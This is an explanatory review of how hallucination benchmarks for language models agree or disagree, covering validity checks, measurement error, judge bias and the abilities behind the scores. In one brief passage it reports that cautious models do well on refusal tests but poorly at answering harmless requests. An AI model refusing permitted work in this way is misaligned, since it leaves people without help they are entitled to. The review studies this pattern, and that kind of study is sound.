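Larger studies find that tests with the same label often rank language models no more similarly than tests with different labels. They also suggest that some of the agreement between tests comes from mixing very small models with very large ones. None of the studies below correlates all four kinds of task (grounded summaries, closed-book questions, biographies and citations) on the same models. The *HALoGEN* correlations leave out short closed-book questions, and the study with the most benchmarks includes no biography or citation tasks.

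### Convergent and discriminant validity

Hong and colleagues' 2024 leaderboard reports separate averages for faithfulness and factuality. This makes sense if the tests within each average rank models in much the same order. If faithfulness tests agree as well with factuality tests as they do with each other, there is little reason to report two scores.

The standard method for both checks comes from a 1959 paper by the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske. A set of tests has convergent validity if those meant to measure the same thing rank people (or models) alike, and discriminant validity if those meant to measure different things agree less. The invented correlations below show why researchers need both checks.

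| Between two faithfulness tests | Between a faithfulness test and a factuality test | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | Faithfulness and factuality are different abilities |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | The two labels describe much the same ability |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | The faithfulness tests have little in common except the label |

Campbell and Fiske pointed out that two tests can agree because they share a method, as when a pupil who is good at multiple-choice exams does well in both history and biology. They proposed measuring every trait with every method, which lets a researcher see whether results depend on the trait or the method.

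### Reasoning and knowledge tests rank models alike

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted these checks to 53 models and 56 benchmarks. The open-weight models range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and the commercial ones include Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 nano. Seventeen of the benchmarks test capabilities, labeled as reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization. The other 39 test safety, for example whether a model refuses harmful requests.

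Desai and colleagues dropped four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the median one. They dropped another four that seemed to reward following the answer format more than getting the answer right. One of those was WikiFact, which asks for short facts such as an author's name and is therefore close to a closed-book hallucination test. The remaining 48 benchmarks formed 1,128 pairs. The team calculated Spearman's rho for each pair and averaged the results within and between labels.

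Capability benchmarks with different labels agreed about as well as those with the same label. With summarization left out, the difference in average agreement rounds to zero. The label "knowledge" therefore doesn't help predict which other capability tests will rank models in the same order as a knowledge test.

The average correlation between the safety benchmarks that shared a label was 0.29 lower than for capability benchmarks. Tests of refusing harmful requests correlated negatively with tests of answering harmless ones (−0.42 on average), because cautious models tend to do well on the first and badly on the second.

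A second analysis used individual questions instead of rankings. It assumes that the chance of a correct answer depends only on a model's ability, θ, and a question's difficulty, b:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

For each pair of benchmarks, the team fitted this formula once with a single ability per model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They then used both versions to predict whether held-out answers were correct. If two benchmarks require different abilities, the version with separate abilities should predict better. The team measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one.

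Modeling separate abilities raised the AUC by 0.011 on average when one benchmark tested knowledge and the other reasoning, and by 0.016 when both tested reasoning. By this measure, two reasoning tests differ from each other at least as much as a reasoning test differs from a knowledge test. The gain was 0.062 when one benchmark tested refusing harmful requests and the other tested answering harmless ones.

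### Why summarization was an exception

Summarization was the only capability label that stood apart from the others. The summarization scores do not measure faithfulness, so this result does not show that faithful summarizing is a separate skill from knowing facts.

The label covers two benchmarks, XSum and CNN/DailyMail, both scored with ROUGE-2, which counts how many two-word sequences a summary shares with a reference summary. For example, the reference "The company reported a loss in March" contains six such sequences. The summary "The company reported a profit in March" matches four of them, although it gets the main fact wrong. "In March the firm lost money" is correct but matches only one.

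The two benchmarks are also the only ones in the study that test summarization and the only ones scored with ROUGE-2. The data therefore cannot show whether their results differ from those of the other benchmarks because of the task or the scoring method.

The knowledge label calls for similar caution. It covers TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, which its creators describe as a test of whether a model is truthful. Desai and colleagues classified it under knowledge because HELM, an earlier large benchmark study, had done so. They ran it as a multiple-choice test and told models to reply with a single letter, so the models could not add invented details.

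On benchmarks with objectively correct answers, the team also counted refusals as errors. The knowledge scores are therefore closer to AA-Omniscience's accuracy column than to its hallucination rate or net score, so they can't show whether knowing facts and declining to guess are separate abilities.

### Does the scoring format matter more than the subject?

Desai and colleagues tested Campbell and Fiske's complication on the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. They distinguished three formats: multiple choice, free text compared with an answer key, and free text graded by a judge model. They then used a partial Mantel test, a regression for data about pairs, to see whether two benchmarks correlate more strongly when they share a label or when they share a format.

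The format and the label both helped, but format had the larger coefficient (0.275, against 0.138 for the label). When the team grouped the formats into two categories, with and without a judge model, format's coefficient rose to 0.526 and the label's fell to −0.058.

The second result is weaker than it looks because the regression has very little data for separating the effect of grading by a judge model from the effect of testing refusal. In this subset, every judge-graded benchmark tests refusal, and only one refusal benchmark uses multiple choice. That benchmark grouped with other multiple-choice tests instead of with the other refusal tests, which supports the format explanation, but it is a single benchmark.

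The study's bias benchmarks provide a better comparison, because several of them score gender bias and racial bias separately. Scores for different kinds of bias on the same benchmark agreed far more than scores for the same kind of bias on different benchmarks, with a gap of 0.72 between the average correlations. Training could explain part of this gap, since a model trained to avoid one kind of bias has probably been trained to avoid the other. But two tests of gender bias should still agree on which models are biased, and these mostly didn't.

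Hallucination tests also differ in format. Vectara uses a classifier, AA-Omniscience compares short answers with a key, and *HalluHard* uses a judge that looks up sources. Some of their disagreement may come from how they score answers. But all four FACTS tests use judge models and still correlate weakly, so sharing a format does not guarantee agreement.

### When a benchmark ranks something else

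Desai and colleagues also looked for benchmarks that rank models by something other than what they are meant to measure. One is BBQ, a test of social bias. A typical item describes two people, Maria and John, who often go to the gym together, and asks which of them is strong. The correct choice is that the question can't be answered. A model may pick John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons poorly.

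BBQ's accuracy ranking correlated more strongly with the reasoning benchmarks than with the other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). A developer could therefore raise a model's BBQ score by improving its reasoning, without making it less biased.

According to Desai and colleagues' summary, *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that model rankings on many safety benchmarks closely follow a score for general capability. The same could be true of a truthfulness test. If a new model ranks higher on such a test only because it is better at everything, its higher rank is little evidence that it is more honest or cautious.

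### How well should two tests of the same thing agree?

Even two good tests of the same ability will not rank models identically, so a baseline is needed to interpret a low correlation. *SSP-Bench* provides one for factual questions. It introduces a program that retrieves Wikipedia passages, writes questions about them and checks that the passage supports each answer. The program then selects questions that some models get right and others get wrong.

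They ran the whole procedure three times and compared the rankings. They also compared the new questions with SimpleQA, TriviaQA (a set of trivia questions) and TruthfulQA, the three older tests that make up the hallucination score on the aiXamine leaderboard. The last column below converts each tau into the share of model pairs that both tests rank in the same order, assuming no ties.

| New questions compared with | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
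|---|---|---|
| Another new set | 0.74 | 87% |
| SimpleQA | 0.70 | 85% |
| TriviaQA | 0.65 | 83% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.29 | 64% |
| The three older tests combined | 0.57 | 78% |

The first row shows roughly the highest agreement we can expect between two benchmarks, since only the questions change. Even so, about one in eight pairs of models swaps places. SimpleQA and TriviaQA agree almost as closely, although different people wrote them at different times.

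The 78% for the combined score is too low a baseline for two tests of factual recall, because the combined score includes TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to misconceptions more than recall. The combined score agrees less well with the new questions than SimpleQA or TriviaQA does alone, so some of the average shift of 3.5 places between the two rankings comes from combining the tests.

*SSP-Bench* reports a more extreme case from safety testing, where a combined score from nine older tests had a tau of −0.016 with results on newly generated harmful requests, meaning almost no agreement. The seven older tests that measure whether a model refuses had a tau of 0.67 on their own. The other two check the output for harmful language, and their rankings had a slight negative correlation with those on the new requests.

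The baseline applies to tests of recall and can't show how stable a ranking is when models differ greatly in how often they abstain. The score treats "I don't know" as acceptable, but models gave that response to only 2.3% of the questions on average, and ranking them by accuracy on attempted questions gives almost the same order (tau 0.93). The questions are also fairly easy, and most models answered more than 85% correctly.

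### Avoiding errors and spotting them

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 14 models can detect hallucinations in text they are given. In one part, other models inserted errors, such as a wrong nationality or founding year, into accurate passages. The model under test had to say whether a passage contained an error and, if so, where.

The other part used records of AI agents, programs in which a language model plans a task and calls tools to carry it out. The team altered one step so that it no longer matched the instructions or the tool's output. In one record, a database lookup returned an author with ID 5, and the altered step gave the ID as 8. A model can catch this error without knowing anything about the author, so this part tests faithfulness, while the passages test factuality.

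Qiu and colleagues report that models which hallucinate less in their own writing also tend to locate inserted errors more accurately. They suggest that both tasks rely on the same store of facts. This is plausible, because a model that has learned webOS runs on LG televisions is less likely to write that it runs on Samsung ones, and more likely to detect that error in another text.

Scores on the two detection tasks, locating factual errors and recognizing altered agent records, correlate only moderately. A new calculation from the published English scores gives a rho of 0.53 (95% interval −0.04 to 0.84). DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked 3rd at locating errors and 12th at recognizing altered records, while Llama 3.3 70B ranked 11th and 5th.

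The agent ranking is fragile, though, because 13 of the 14 models scored between 65.8% and 72.4% on a test where guessing would give about 50%. In Chinese, most models scored close to 50%, so their order is nearly meaningless. Five of the 14 are versions of Qwen3, so the interval is probably too narrow.

### Why a wide range of models raises correlations

Suppose a model's score on each of two tests is the sum of two parts: a general ability G, which counts equally on both, and a specific skill S, which is independent from one test to the other. If S varies equally on both tests, the correlation between the scores is

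variance of G / (variance of G + variance of S).

In a sample of models from tiny to the largest, G might have a standard deviation of 20 points and S one of 10. The correlation is then 400 / (400 + 100) = 0.8. Among leading commercial models, which are all strong, G might have a standard deviation of only 5 points while that of S stays at 10. The correlation then falls to 25 / (25 + 100) = 0.2, even though the tests are the same.

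Model size is the obvious source of such a general ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, argues that size dominates benchmark results. Psychologists use factor analysis to infer a few underlying abilities from many test scores. When applied to language models, it tends to produce a main "ability" that mostly reflects the number of parameters. Kearns instead built a statistical model in which size influences abilities, and abilities influence scores with some measurement error. This removed the dominant factor in results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public table of open models.

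The *SSP-Bench* scores show how range affects real rankings. The paper's published correlations cover 20 models, but an appendix lists scores for 24. The table below splits those 24 by their score on the older tests and compares their ranking on those tests with their ranking on the new questions. The rho values are new calculations.

| Models | rho | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 | 0.82 | 0.59 to 0.93 |
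| Top 12 on the older tests | 0.62 | 0.01 to 0.89 |
| Bottom 12 on the older tests | 0.73 | 0.19 to 0.93 |

The correlation is lower within each half of the models than across the full set, even though the questions and scoring are the same. It drops most in the top half, because those models' scores on the new questions span only about 6 points. Gemma 3 1B, a very small model that came last on both, raises the correlation somewhat in the bottom half.

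This complicates the main result from Desai and colleagues. The largest open model they tested has more than a thousand times as many parameters as the smallest, so the large models could lead on both reasoning and knowledge even if these were quite different abilities. They acknowledge that they did not adjust for general ability, and suggest that later work do so before comparing benchmarks. They found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis on models released since October 2024. But that group still mixes models as small as Gemma 3 4B with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so this result doesn't settle the question.

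The grounded and closed-book FACTS tests correlate with a rho of only 0.28. The fairest baseline here for that result is the 0.62 from the top half of the *SSP-Bench* models, though even that half is more varied than the FACTS sample because it includes older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. We would expect a gap like this if the two FACTS tests measure partly different abilities, but the intervals overlap so much that chance could also explain it. Comparing 0.28 with the 0.82 for all 24 models would make the disagreement look far more certain than it is.

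The narrow FACTS sample is still more relevant for choosing between leading commercial models. The wider samples are more useful for a developer who needs a model small enough to run on a phone and wants to know how much less reliable it will be.

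## How much of the disagreement is measurement error?

Measurement error probably explains only a modest part of the disagreement between the grounded and closed-book FACTS tests. It could explain much more on Vectara's leaderboard, where many models have similar scores. Large tests have enough questions that random variation in their selection and wording matters little. Grading is the bigger risk because a judge can grade some models more strictly than others.

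### How noise lowers a correlation

Two tests of the same ability will rank models differently if their scores are noisy. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from lasting differences between models rather than from chance. It is also the correlation to expect between two equally good versions of the test. Noise lowers, or attenuates, a correlation as follows:

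observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability 1 × reliability 2)

Suppose two abilities have a true correlation of 0.6, and the tests have reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.9. The observed correlation will be about 0.6 × √(0.7 × 0.9), or 0.48.

The formula can also estimate the true correlation from the observed one. With the same two reliabilities, the observed correlation of 0.28 between FACTS Grounding and Parametric would correspond to a true correlation of 0.35. If the two tests measured exactly the same thing, both would need a reliability of just 0.28 to produce the observed correlation, so two versions of either test would barely agree.

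The formula is only approximate for rank correlations. It also assumes that errors are random and that errors on one test are unrelated to errors on the other. A judge that always underrates one model breaks this assumption and could affect the correlation more than the formula allows.

### Choice of questions

When every model answers the same questions once, reliability depends on three quantities:

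reliability = model variance / (model variance + residual variance / number of questions)

Model variance comes from some models being better overall. Residual variance is the variation in single answers that remains after accounting for the model's overall level and the question's difficulty.

In *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 79 models the same 80 creative prompts, such as writing a story that stays within a sheet of facts, and scored each answer for imagination and hallucination. Differences between prompts accounted for 74.5% of the variance in scores and differences between models for 0.41%, which appears to undermine any ranking of the models.

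These percentages evidently describe the imagination scores, because they give the same reliability that Tang and colleagues report for imagination, 0.57. The residual is about 25.1%, and 0.41 / (0.41 + 25.1/80) = 0.57. Their hallucination scores were more reliable, at 0.77.

The 74.5% doesn't appear in the formula because all the models answer the same prompts, and a hard prompt is equally hard for every model. It would matter if models answered different prompts. If prompt difficulty counts as error, the same imagination scores have a reliability of only 0.25. Tang and colleagues could tell 54 of 1,653 pairs of models apart when they compared scores prompt by prompt, but none when they ignored which prompt each score came from.

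The test is also an extreme case. Its tasks range from fiction to programming, so their difficulty varies greatly, and it has only 80 prompts, a small number for telling similar models apart. With 2,000 prompts of the same kind, the formula gives a reliability of 0.97, even though models would still account for only 0.41% of the variance.

The FACTS tests are about that large, and model scores on them differ much more. Grounding scores have a standard deviation of 13 points across the 15 models, and the margin of 2.2 points on o3's score implies a standard error of about 1.1. Error from the choice of questions is therefore less than 1% of the variance, which gives a reliability of about 0.99. The same calculation gives more than 0.99 for Parametric and about 0.98 for Search, where the scores are closer together.

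Models can also give different answers to the same prompt. Tang and colleagues reran 43 models at a temperature of 0 (temperature controls the randomness in choosing each word) and compared the results with those at 0.85. The two hallucination rankings had a correlation of 0.88. Some of the difference between them comes from random variation on a test of only 80 prompts, so a larger test would probably show closer agreement.

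### Prompt wording

Small changes to a prompt can change many answers and still leave the ranking almost intact. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tested 16 open models on eight benchmarks, using several versions of each prompt. For Med-HALT, a set of medical multiple-choice questions, they only shuffled the options. Llama 2 13B Chat changed its choice on 60.5% of the questions, but its accuracy stayed near 34.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Roughly as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

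Ganesh and colleagues call this prompt multiplicity, and argue that accuracy hides an important difference between models. Llama 3 8B Instruct had almost the same accuracy on Med-HALT (34.6%) as Llama 2 13B Chat, but changed its choice on only 31.0% of the questions. Its errors were more often stable, while those of Llama 2 13B Chat looked more like guesses. Asking again can sometimes reveal a guess, but not an error that the model repeats each time.

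The effect on a ranking by accuracy is small, though. Ganesh and colleagues report the average accuracy of six models and its standard deviation across prompts. Comparing the variation between prompts with the variation between models gives a reliability of about 0.98 on Med-HALT and TruthfulQA, and 0.96 on Wiki-FACTOR, where a program paraphrased the text.

These figures may understate the measurement error in hallucination leaderboards. All the benchmarks were multiple choice, so the models could not decline to answer, and a prompt that encourages abstention could change a net score far more than reshuffling the options does. Search adds another source of variation. When Ganesh and colleagues gave models passages retrieved from Wikipedia, accuracy improved overall, but some previously stable answers became inconsistent. Paraphrasing the prompt often changed which documents the retrieval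 program found.

### Judges that make many mistakes

A judge can be wrong about many individual answers and still rank models correctly. Say that it catches a share s of the bad answers and wrongly flags a share f of the good ones. If a model's true hallucination rate is r, then

measured rate = r × s + (1 − r) × f.

Suppose a judge catches 70% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 10% of good answers. A model with a true hallucination rate of 10% then gets a measured rate of 16%, and one with a true rate of 20% gets 22%. Both measured rates are wrong, but the models are still in the right order. If the first model's style leads the judge to flag 20% of its good answers instead, its measured rate rises to 25% and the order reverses. The ranking therefore depends on whether the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on every model.

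*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) checked automatic detectors against human labels. The team, most of whom worked at Vectara, used 66 articles from the company's original leaderboard, chosen because the detectors disagreed on them, each with summaries by ten models. The best detector, GPT-4-Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of 58%, and a version of HHEM, the classifier behind Vectara's leaderboard, reached 56%. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's success rates on hallucinated and faithful summaries, so guessing gives 50%.

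Those results are low partly because the test examples were selected for disagreement between detectors. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tested HHEM-2.1-Open on three datasets that were not selected this way and found balanced accuracies of 64% to 77%, where guessing would score 50%.

Despite these errors, Vectara's ranking of the ten models was close to the human one. A new calculation from the *FaithBench* results gives a rank correlation (rho) of 0.90 (95% interval 0.54 to 0.98) when only clear and unwelcome hallucinations count. The human ranking is also uncertain, because it rests on at most 66 summaries per model, all hard cases. Annotators working alone sometimes agreed no better than chance, though they agreed much more after discussing their differences.

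A later comparison by Tamber and colleagues was much less favourable to the leaderboard. It counted all suspected hallucinations, including harmless and disputed ones, and found that the leaderboard put 16 of the 45 pairs of models in the opposite order from the human labels, a tau of 0.29. Counting the same categories in the original *FaithBench* results gives only six reversed pairs and two ties. Between the two comparisons, the dataset had grown to 75 articles and the team had changed how it combined the annotators' labels. If such changes can turn six reversals into 16, the validity of the old ranking is far from settled.

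Tamber and colleagues also introduced a better judge, FaithJudge, which grades a summary after reading other models' summaries of the same article, with human notes on their errors. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, it reached a balanced accuracy of 84%, catching 322 of 396 clearly hallucinated summaries and passing 176 of 203 faithful ones. Its ranking differed from the human one on six pairs of models instead of 16. But the method needs human labels for every article, so it can't easily grade a leaderboard with thousands of new documents.

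FaithJudge also provides some evidence against the suspicion that Gemini 2.5 Flash did well on FACTS Grounding because it helped grade itself. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists 12 selected models, of which Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest hallucination rate, at 6.3%, compared with 6.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 11.9% for GPT-4.1. So an OpenAI judge also placed the two Gemini models well ahead of GPT-4.1. This doesn't rule out a smaller bias on FACTS.

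### When two metrics disagree about the same answers

Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, argue that some hallucination metrics only appear to work. They compared six types of metric, from simple word overlap to GPT-4 as a judge, on conversations and questions. The metrics mostly correlated weakly with one another, and one had a moderate negative correlation with GPT-4's judgments on some of the data.

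GPT-4 agreed best with human labels, averaging 0.74 where guessing would score roughly 0.5. A classifier trained on conversations scored 0.83 on one set of conversations but 0.49 on another. Two other metrics labeled every response in two of the datasets as a hallucination, and they often matched the better metrics there only because most of the responses were hallucinated.

The study covers 37 models with between 125 million and 70 billion parameters. The results show how a metric can favour one family of models. The Gemma models often declined to answer, so their responses had little in common with the reference text and scored badly on similarity, but GPT-4 rated them well because they had not made anything up.

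Metrics that agree only weakly on individual responses could still rank 37 models similarly, since unrelated errors average out over many responses. The Gemma result is more worrying for leaderboards because that error doesn't average out. The older metrics are less relevant to FACTS and AA-Omniscience, which use judge models, than to leaderboards that use classifiers.

### Labels that penalize true statements

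Some grading errors come from an unclear definition of hallucination. If a test is meant to measure factuality but the judge checks for faithfulness, the judge might reject "Canberra, a planned city founded in 1913" because the answer key contains only "Canberra".

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, measured how often this happens. They collected answers from three small models to 300 questions drawn from three standard benchmarks. One person labeled all 900 answers as factually correct or hallucinated, and another independently labeled 300 of them. The two labelers' agreement was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

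Seven judge models then labeled the same answers under different instructions. A faithfulness prompt required them to reject anything the answer key didn't support, while a factual prompt required them to reject only contradictions and false specific claims. The table shows some of the resulting hallucination rates, calculated by adding each judge's published bias to the human rate.

| Grader | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
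|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 38.0% | 44.7% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness prompt | 79.3% | 81.0% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.4, factual prompt | 37.7% | 47.0% | 58.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, factual prompt | 22.3% | 20.7% | 12.7% |

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected 99% of Mistral's answers, and its agreement with the human labels on those answers was close to chance (kappa = 0.02). Yet it ranked the three models in the same order as the human labels. With the factual prompt, Llama 3 8B ranked them in the reverse order because it missed most hallucinations, including the largest share of Mistral's.

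The other judges showed the same pattern. The four commercial ones ranked the models in the same order as humans did under both prompts and under a longer version of the factual prompt. The three small open judges did so in only two of nine combinations of judge and prompt. Three models are too few to establish a rule, and some of the gaps could be due to chance. But the results suggest that a strong judge can preserve the order even when its rates are badly wrong, and that a weak judge may not.

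Changing the definition of hallucination can also change a model's rank when humans do the grading. *FaithBench* ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4th of ten when it counted only clear and unwelcome hallucinations, but joint 7th when it also counted disputed statements and harmless additions, such as true background facts that weren't in the article. Neither ranking is a mistake, because they measure different things. A lawyer summarizing a witness statement would want the second, stricter ranking.

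### Vectara's old and new articles

Vectara changed the articles in its test in late 2025, so comparing its old and new rankings can serve as a control. If they rank the same models differently, a disagreement between Vectara and AA-Omniscience is weaker evidence that summarizing and recalling facts are different abilities.

The old set was probably too small to rank the leaders reliably. With 1,000 articles, a model with a true hallucination rate of 2% has a standard error of 0.44 percentage points. The best models had bunched together by then. If their true rates had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the old test's reliability among them would be about 0.56.

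The new set is nearly eight times as large and more reliable. Across the 11 models that CodingFleet copied in May 2026, its reliability is about 0.96 if the choice of articles is the only source of error counted. The attenuation formula then predicts a correlation of only about 0.73 between the old and new rankings of the leaders, even if both sets measured exactly the same ability. This is an estimate of the highest correlation to expect, not an observed result.

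A lower observed value would still be hard to interpret, because Vectara also changed the prompt and moved to a newer version of its classifier when it changed the articles. Half of the old articles were shorter than about 217 words, while some of the new ones are far longer. If a model summarizes short news stories well but long contracts poorly, its change in rank would reflect a real difference in performance. The control can therefore show that a Vectara rank is unstable, but not how much of the instability is measurement error.

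### Which reversals are too large to be error?

The attenuation formula can show how unreliable the FACTS tests would have to be for measurement error to explain their disagreement. The table gives the correlation between Grounding and Parametric, and the upper end of its 95% interval, corrected under three assumptions.

| Reliability of Grounding | Reliability of Parametric | Corrected rho (observed 0.28) | Corrected upper end (observed 0.70) |
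|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.44 | above 1 |

The top row allows for about as much error as the choice and wording of questions would introduce. The middle row allows for a lot of grading error, and the bottom row treats half of the variation in Grounding scores as noise. Even then, error accounts for less than a quarter of the gap between 0.28 and perfect agreement.

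The last column shows that the small number of models is a bigger problem than noise. A correlation can't exceed 1, so the bottom entry means the data would be compatible with perfect agreement across models in general. But perfect agreement could produce these data only if the tests were very noisy and the 15 models happened to be unusually unrepresentative.

Grounding and Parametric rank 43 of the 105 pairs of models in opposite orders. Each score has a margin of error of about 2.2 points, so a gap between two models has to exceed about 3 points to be clearly larger than chance would produce. In 31 of those 43 pairs, the gap is that large on both tests. If the other 12 reversals were all due to chance, and none of the agreements were, Kendall's tau would rise from 0.18 to 0.41.

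The reversal between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash is among the least likely to be measurement error. Gemini 2.5 Flash leads by 33.7 points on Grounding, and o3 leads by 26.4 on Parametric. The margins of error don't cover mistakes by the judges, which disagreed with human raters on about a quarter of the Grounding responses. But those mistakes could erase the 33.7-point gap only if most of them lowered o3's score or raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

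The reversal between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 is less certain. Claude Opus 4.7 gave far fewer wrong answers on AA-Omniscience, and that advantage is well outside the margin of error. GPT-5.5 leads by only 2.7 points on Vectara's test. That is more than the error from the choice of articles, which is about 1 point for a difference between two models. But the gap would disappear if the classifier's rate of wrongly flagging faithful summaries were 3 percentage points higher for Claude than for GPT-5.5. A bias of that size is quite possible, given how often HHEM disagrees with human annotators.

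## Which abilities explain the disagreement that remains?

The disagreement that measurement error can't explain probably arises because models differ in several abilities and each test rewards a different mix of them.

Four abilities could plausibly explain the remaining disagreement. The first is stored knowledge, the facts a model can recall. The second is recognizing its limits, which means declining to answer when it doesn't have the fact. The third is source restraint, which means keeping to a supplied source without adding to it or changing it. The fourth is finding and attributing sources, which means looking up evidence and citing works that support the claim. There is fairly good evidence that stored knowledge and source restraint are separate abilities, but much less evidence on finding and attributing sources.

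### What each kind of test rewards

| Kind of test | Relies mainly on | Also relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of a supplied document | Keeping to the source | Recognizing when the text is too thin to summarize |
| Closed-book questions ranked by accuracy | Stored knowledge | Willingness to guess |
| Closed-book questions ranked by net score | Stored knowledge, recognizing limits | |
| Questions about invented things | Recognizing limits | |
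| Biographies from memory | Stored knowledge | Recognizing limits |
| Long cited answers with web search | Finding and attributing sources | Keeping to the source |

These entries follow from how the tests work. Nobody has measured how much each ability contributes to each score.

### How two models swap places

A small model with invented numbers shows how two abilities can produce opposite rankings. Let K be a system's knowledge and R its source restraint, both from 0 to 100, and let w be the weight that a test gives to knowledge:

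score = w × K + (1 − w) × R

Fir scores higher than Gum on knowledge (K = 80 versus 50) but lower on restraint (R = 50 versus 70), as it often adds information that isn't in its sources.

| Weight on knowledge (w) | Fir | Gum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53 | 68 |
| 0.4 | 62 | 62 |
| 0.6 | 68 | 58 |
| 0.9 | 77 | 52 |

Gum wins when a test's weight is below 0.4, and Fir wins when it is above 0.4. The turning point is the gap in restraint divided by the sum of the two gaps, or 20 / (30 + 20). Neither system changes between tests, and there is no measurement error.

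The same idea gives a correlation for a large group of models. If K and R are independent and vary equally between models, two tests with weights w₁ and w₂ have a correlation of

(w₁w₂ + (1 − w₁)(1 − w₂)) / √((w₁² + (1 − w₁)²) × (w₂² + (1 − w₂)²)).

Suppose two benchmarks each score models on a weighted average of the same two abilities, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If the first ability has a weight of 0.1 in one benchmark and 0.9 in the other, the correlation between their scores is 0.22, near the 0.28 between FACTS Grounding and Parametric. With weights of 0.6 and 0.9, it is 0.89. Many other combinations of weights and abilities would also give about 0.28, so the match shows only that two abilities are enough to produce a correlation that low.

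Experiments give stronger evidence than leaderboards about which abilities explain the remaining disagreement. In an experiment, researchers change one thing about a model and test it again. A leaderboard compares finished products that differ in size, data, training and age, so any explanation of its pattern is an inference.

### Stored knowledge grows with size

Larger models recall more facts. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports this for 16 open models from four families, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Recall rose by about the same amount with each doubling in size, and size accounted for 79% of the variation between models. Llama models recalled more than their size would predict, while Gemma and Qwen models recalled less, so training matters too.

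*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) found an even closer link. On its test of 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, size accounted for 91% of the variation among 93 open-weight models. Li's explanation is that a model can work out a sum but has to store a fact such as the year a bridge opened. Storing the right year out of 500 plausible ones takes about 9 bits, and earlier research estimated that models can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

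Li's choice of questions strengthens the link somewhat, because he dropped any question that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong. But size also accounted for 90% of the variation in scores on SimpleQA, which did not use that filter, although only ten models had scores.

Li's comparison of older and newer models is stronger evidence that recall and reasoning are separate abilities. On his recall questions, new models did no better than older ones of the same size. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions that require reasoning, scores at a given size rose by about 2 points a month. Developers have evidently found ways to improve reasoning, but not recall, without adding parameters. Larger models still score higher on both, which helps explain why Desai and colleagues found that reasoning and knowledge tests rank models alike.

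All of this evidence comes from comparing finished models, and larger models have usually also trained on more text. The evidence fits the FACTS results, in which smaller models fell much further behind on closed-book questions than on grounded ones.

### Recognizing limits is only partly separate from knowledge

Two models can know the same amount and still differ in how often they make things up. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were equally accurate on AA-Omniscience when it launched, but the hallucination rates that Jackson and colleagues report imply that Grok 4 answered about 39% of all questions incorrectly and GPT-5 about 49%.

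Such a gap could mean only that Grok 4 is more cautious, not that it is better at recognizing what it doesn't know. A model that declined half of all questions at random would also give fewer wrong answers. Refusals can also make a model seem to know less than it does. Li warns that a strict refusal policy can hide tens of percentage points of what a model could have answered.

Some limits are facts that a model can learn. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tests models on programming requests that none can properly fulfil. Some requests are impossible in theory, while others involve plausible names for software that nobody has published. On the theoretically impossible requests, the hallucination rate was 84% for models with up to 7 billion parameters and 32% for those with at least 80 billion. Size helped far less with the plausible names.

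The difference makes sense because textbooks explain that certain problems have no solution, so a model that has absorbed more text is more likely to refuse them. But no textbook lists all the packages that don't exist, so to refuse those, a model has to react to having no memory of them.

Partial knowledge creates a similar difficulty, because a model that can identify a museum but lacks its founding date can always give a plausible year. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), models with 8 to 32 billion parameters failed to identify the subject properly in 55% of responses, compared with 12% for larger commercial models. Errors about the details were only about a quarter less common among the larger models. Li found that models gave wrong answers to 37–47% of questions about founding years, but to fewer than 1% of questions about capitals.

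### Removing knowledge without harming source use

The strongest evidence that knowledge and source use are separate comes from *Knowledgeless Language Models*, in which Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) trained small models in matched pairs. One model in each pair learned from ordinary text. The other learned from the same text with names replaced by placeholders such as PERSON184, so it had little chance to learn facts about particular people, places or organizations. Both models had the same design, amount of data and training settings.

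The table gives the accuracy of the largest pair, with 3 billion parameters each, on two sets of factual questions.

| Test | Ordinary text | Names removed |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA, from memory | 40.3% | 3.8% |
| LAMA, with a supplied text | 46.8% | 49.8% |
| SQuAD, from memory | 39.7% | 1.9% |
| SQuAD, with a supplied text | 50.5% | 53.9% |

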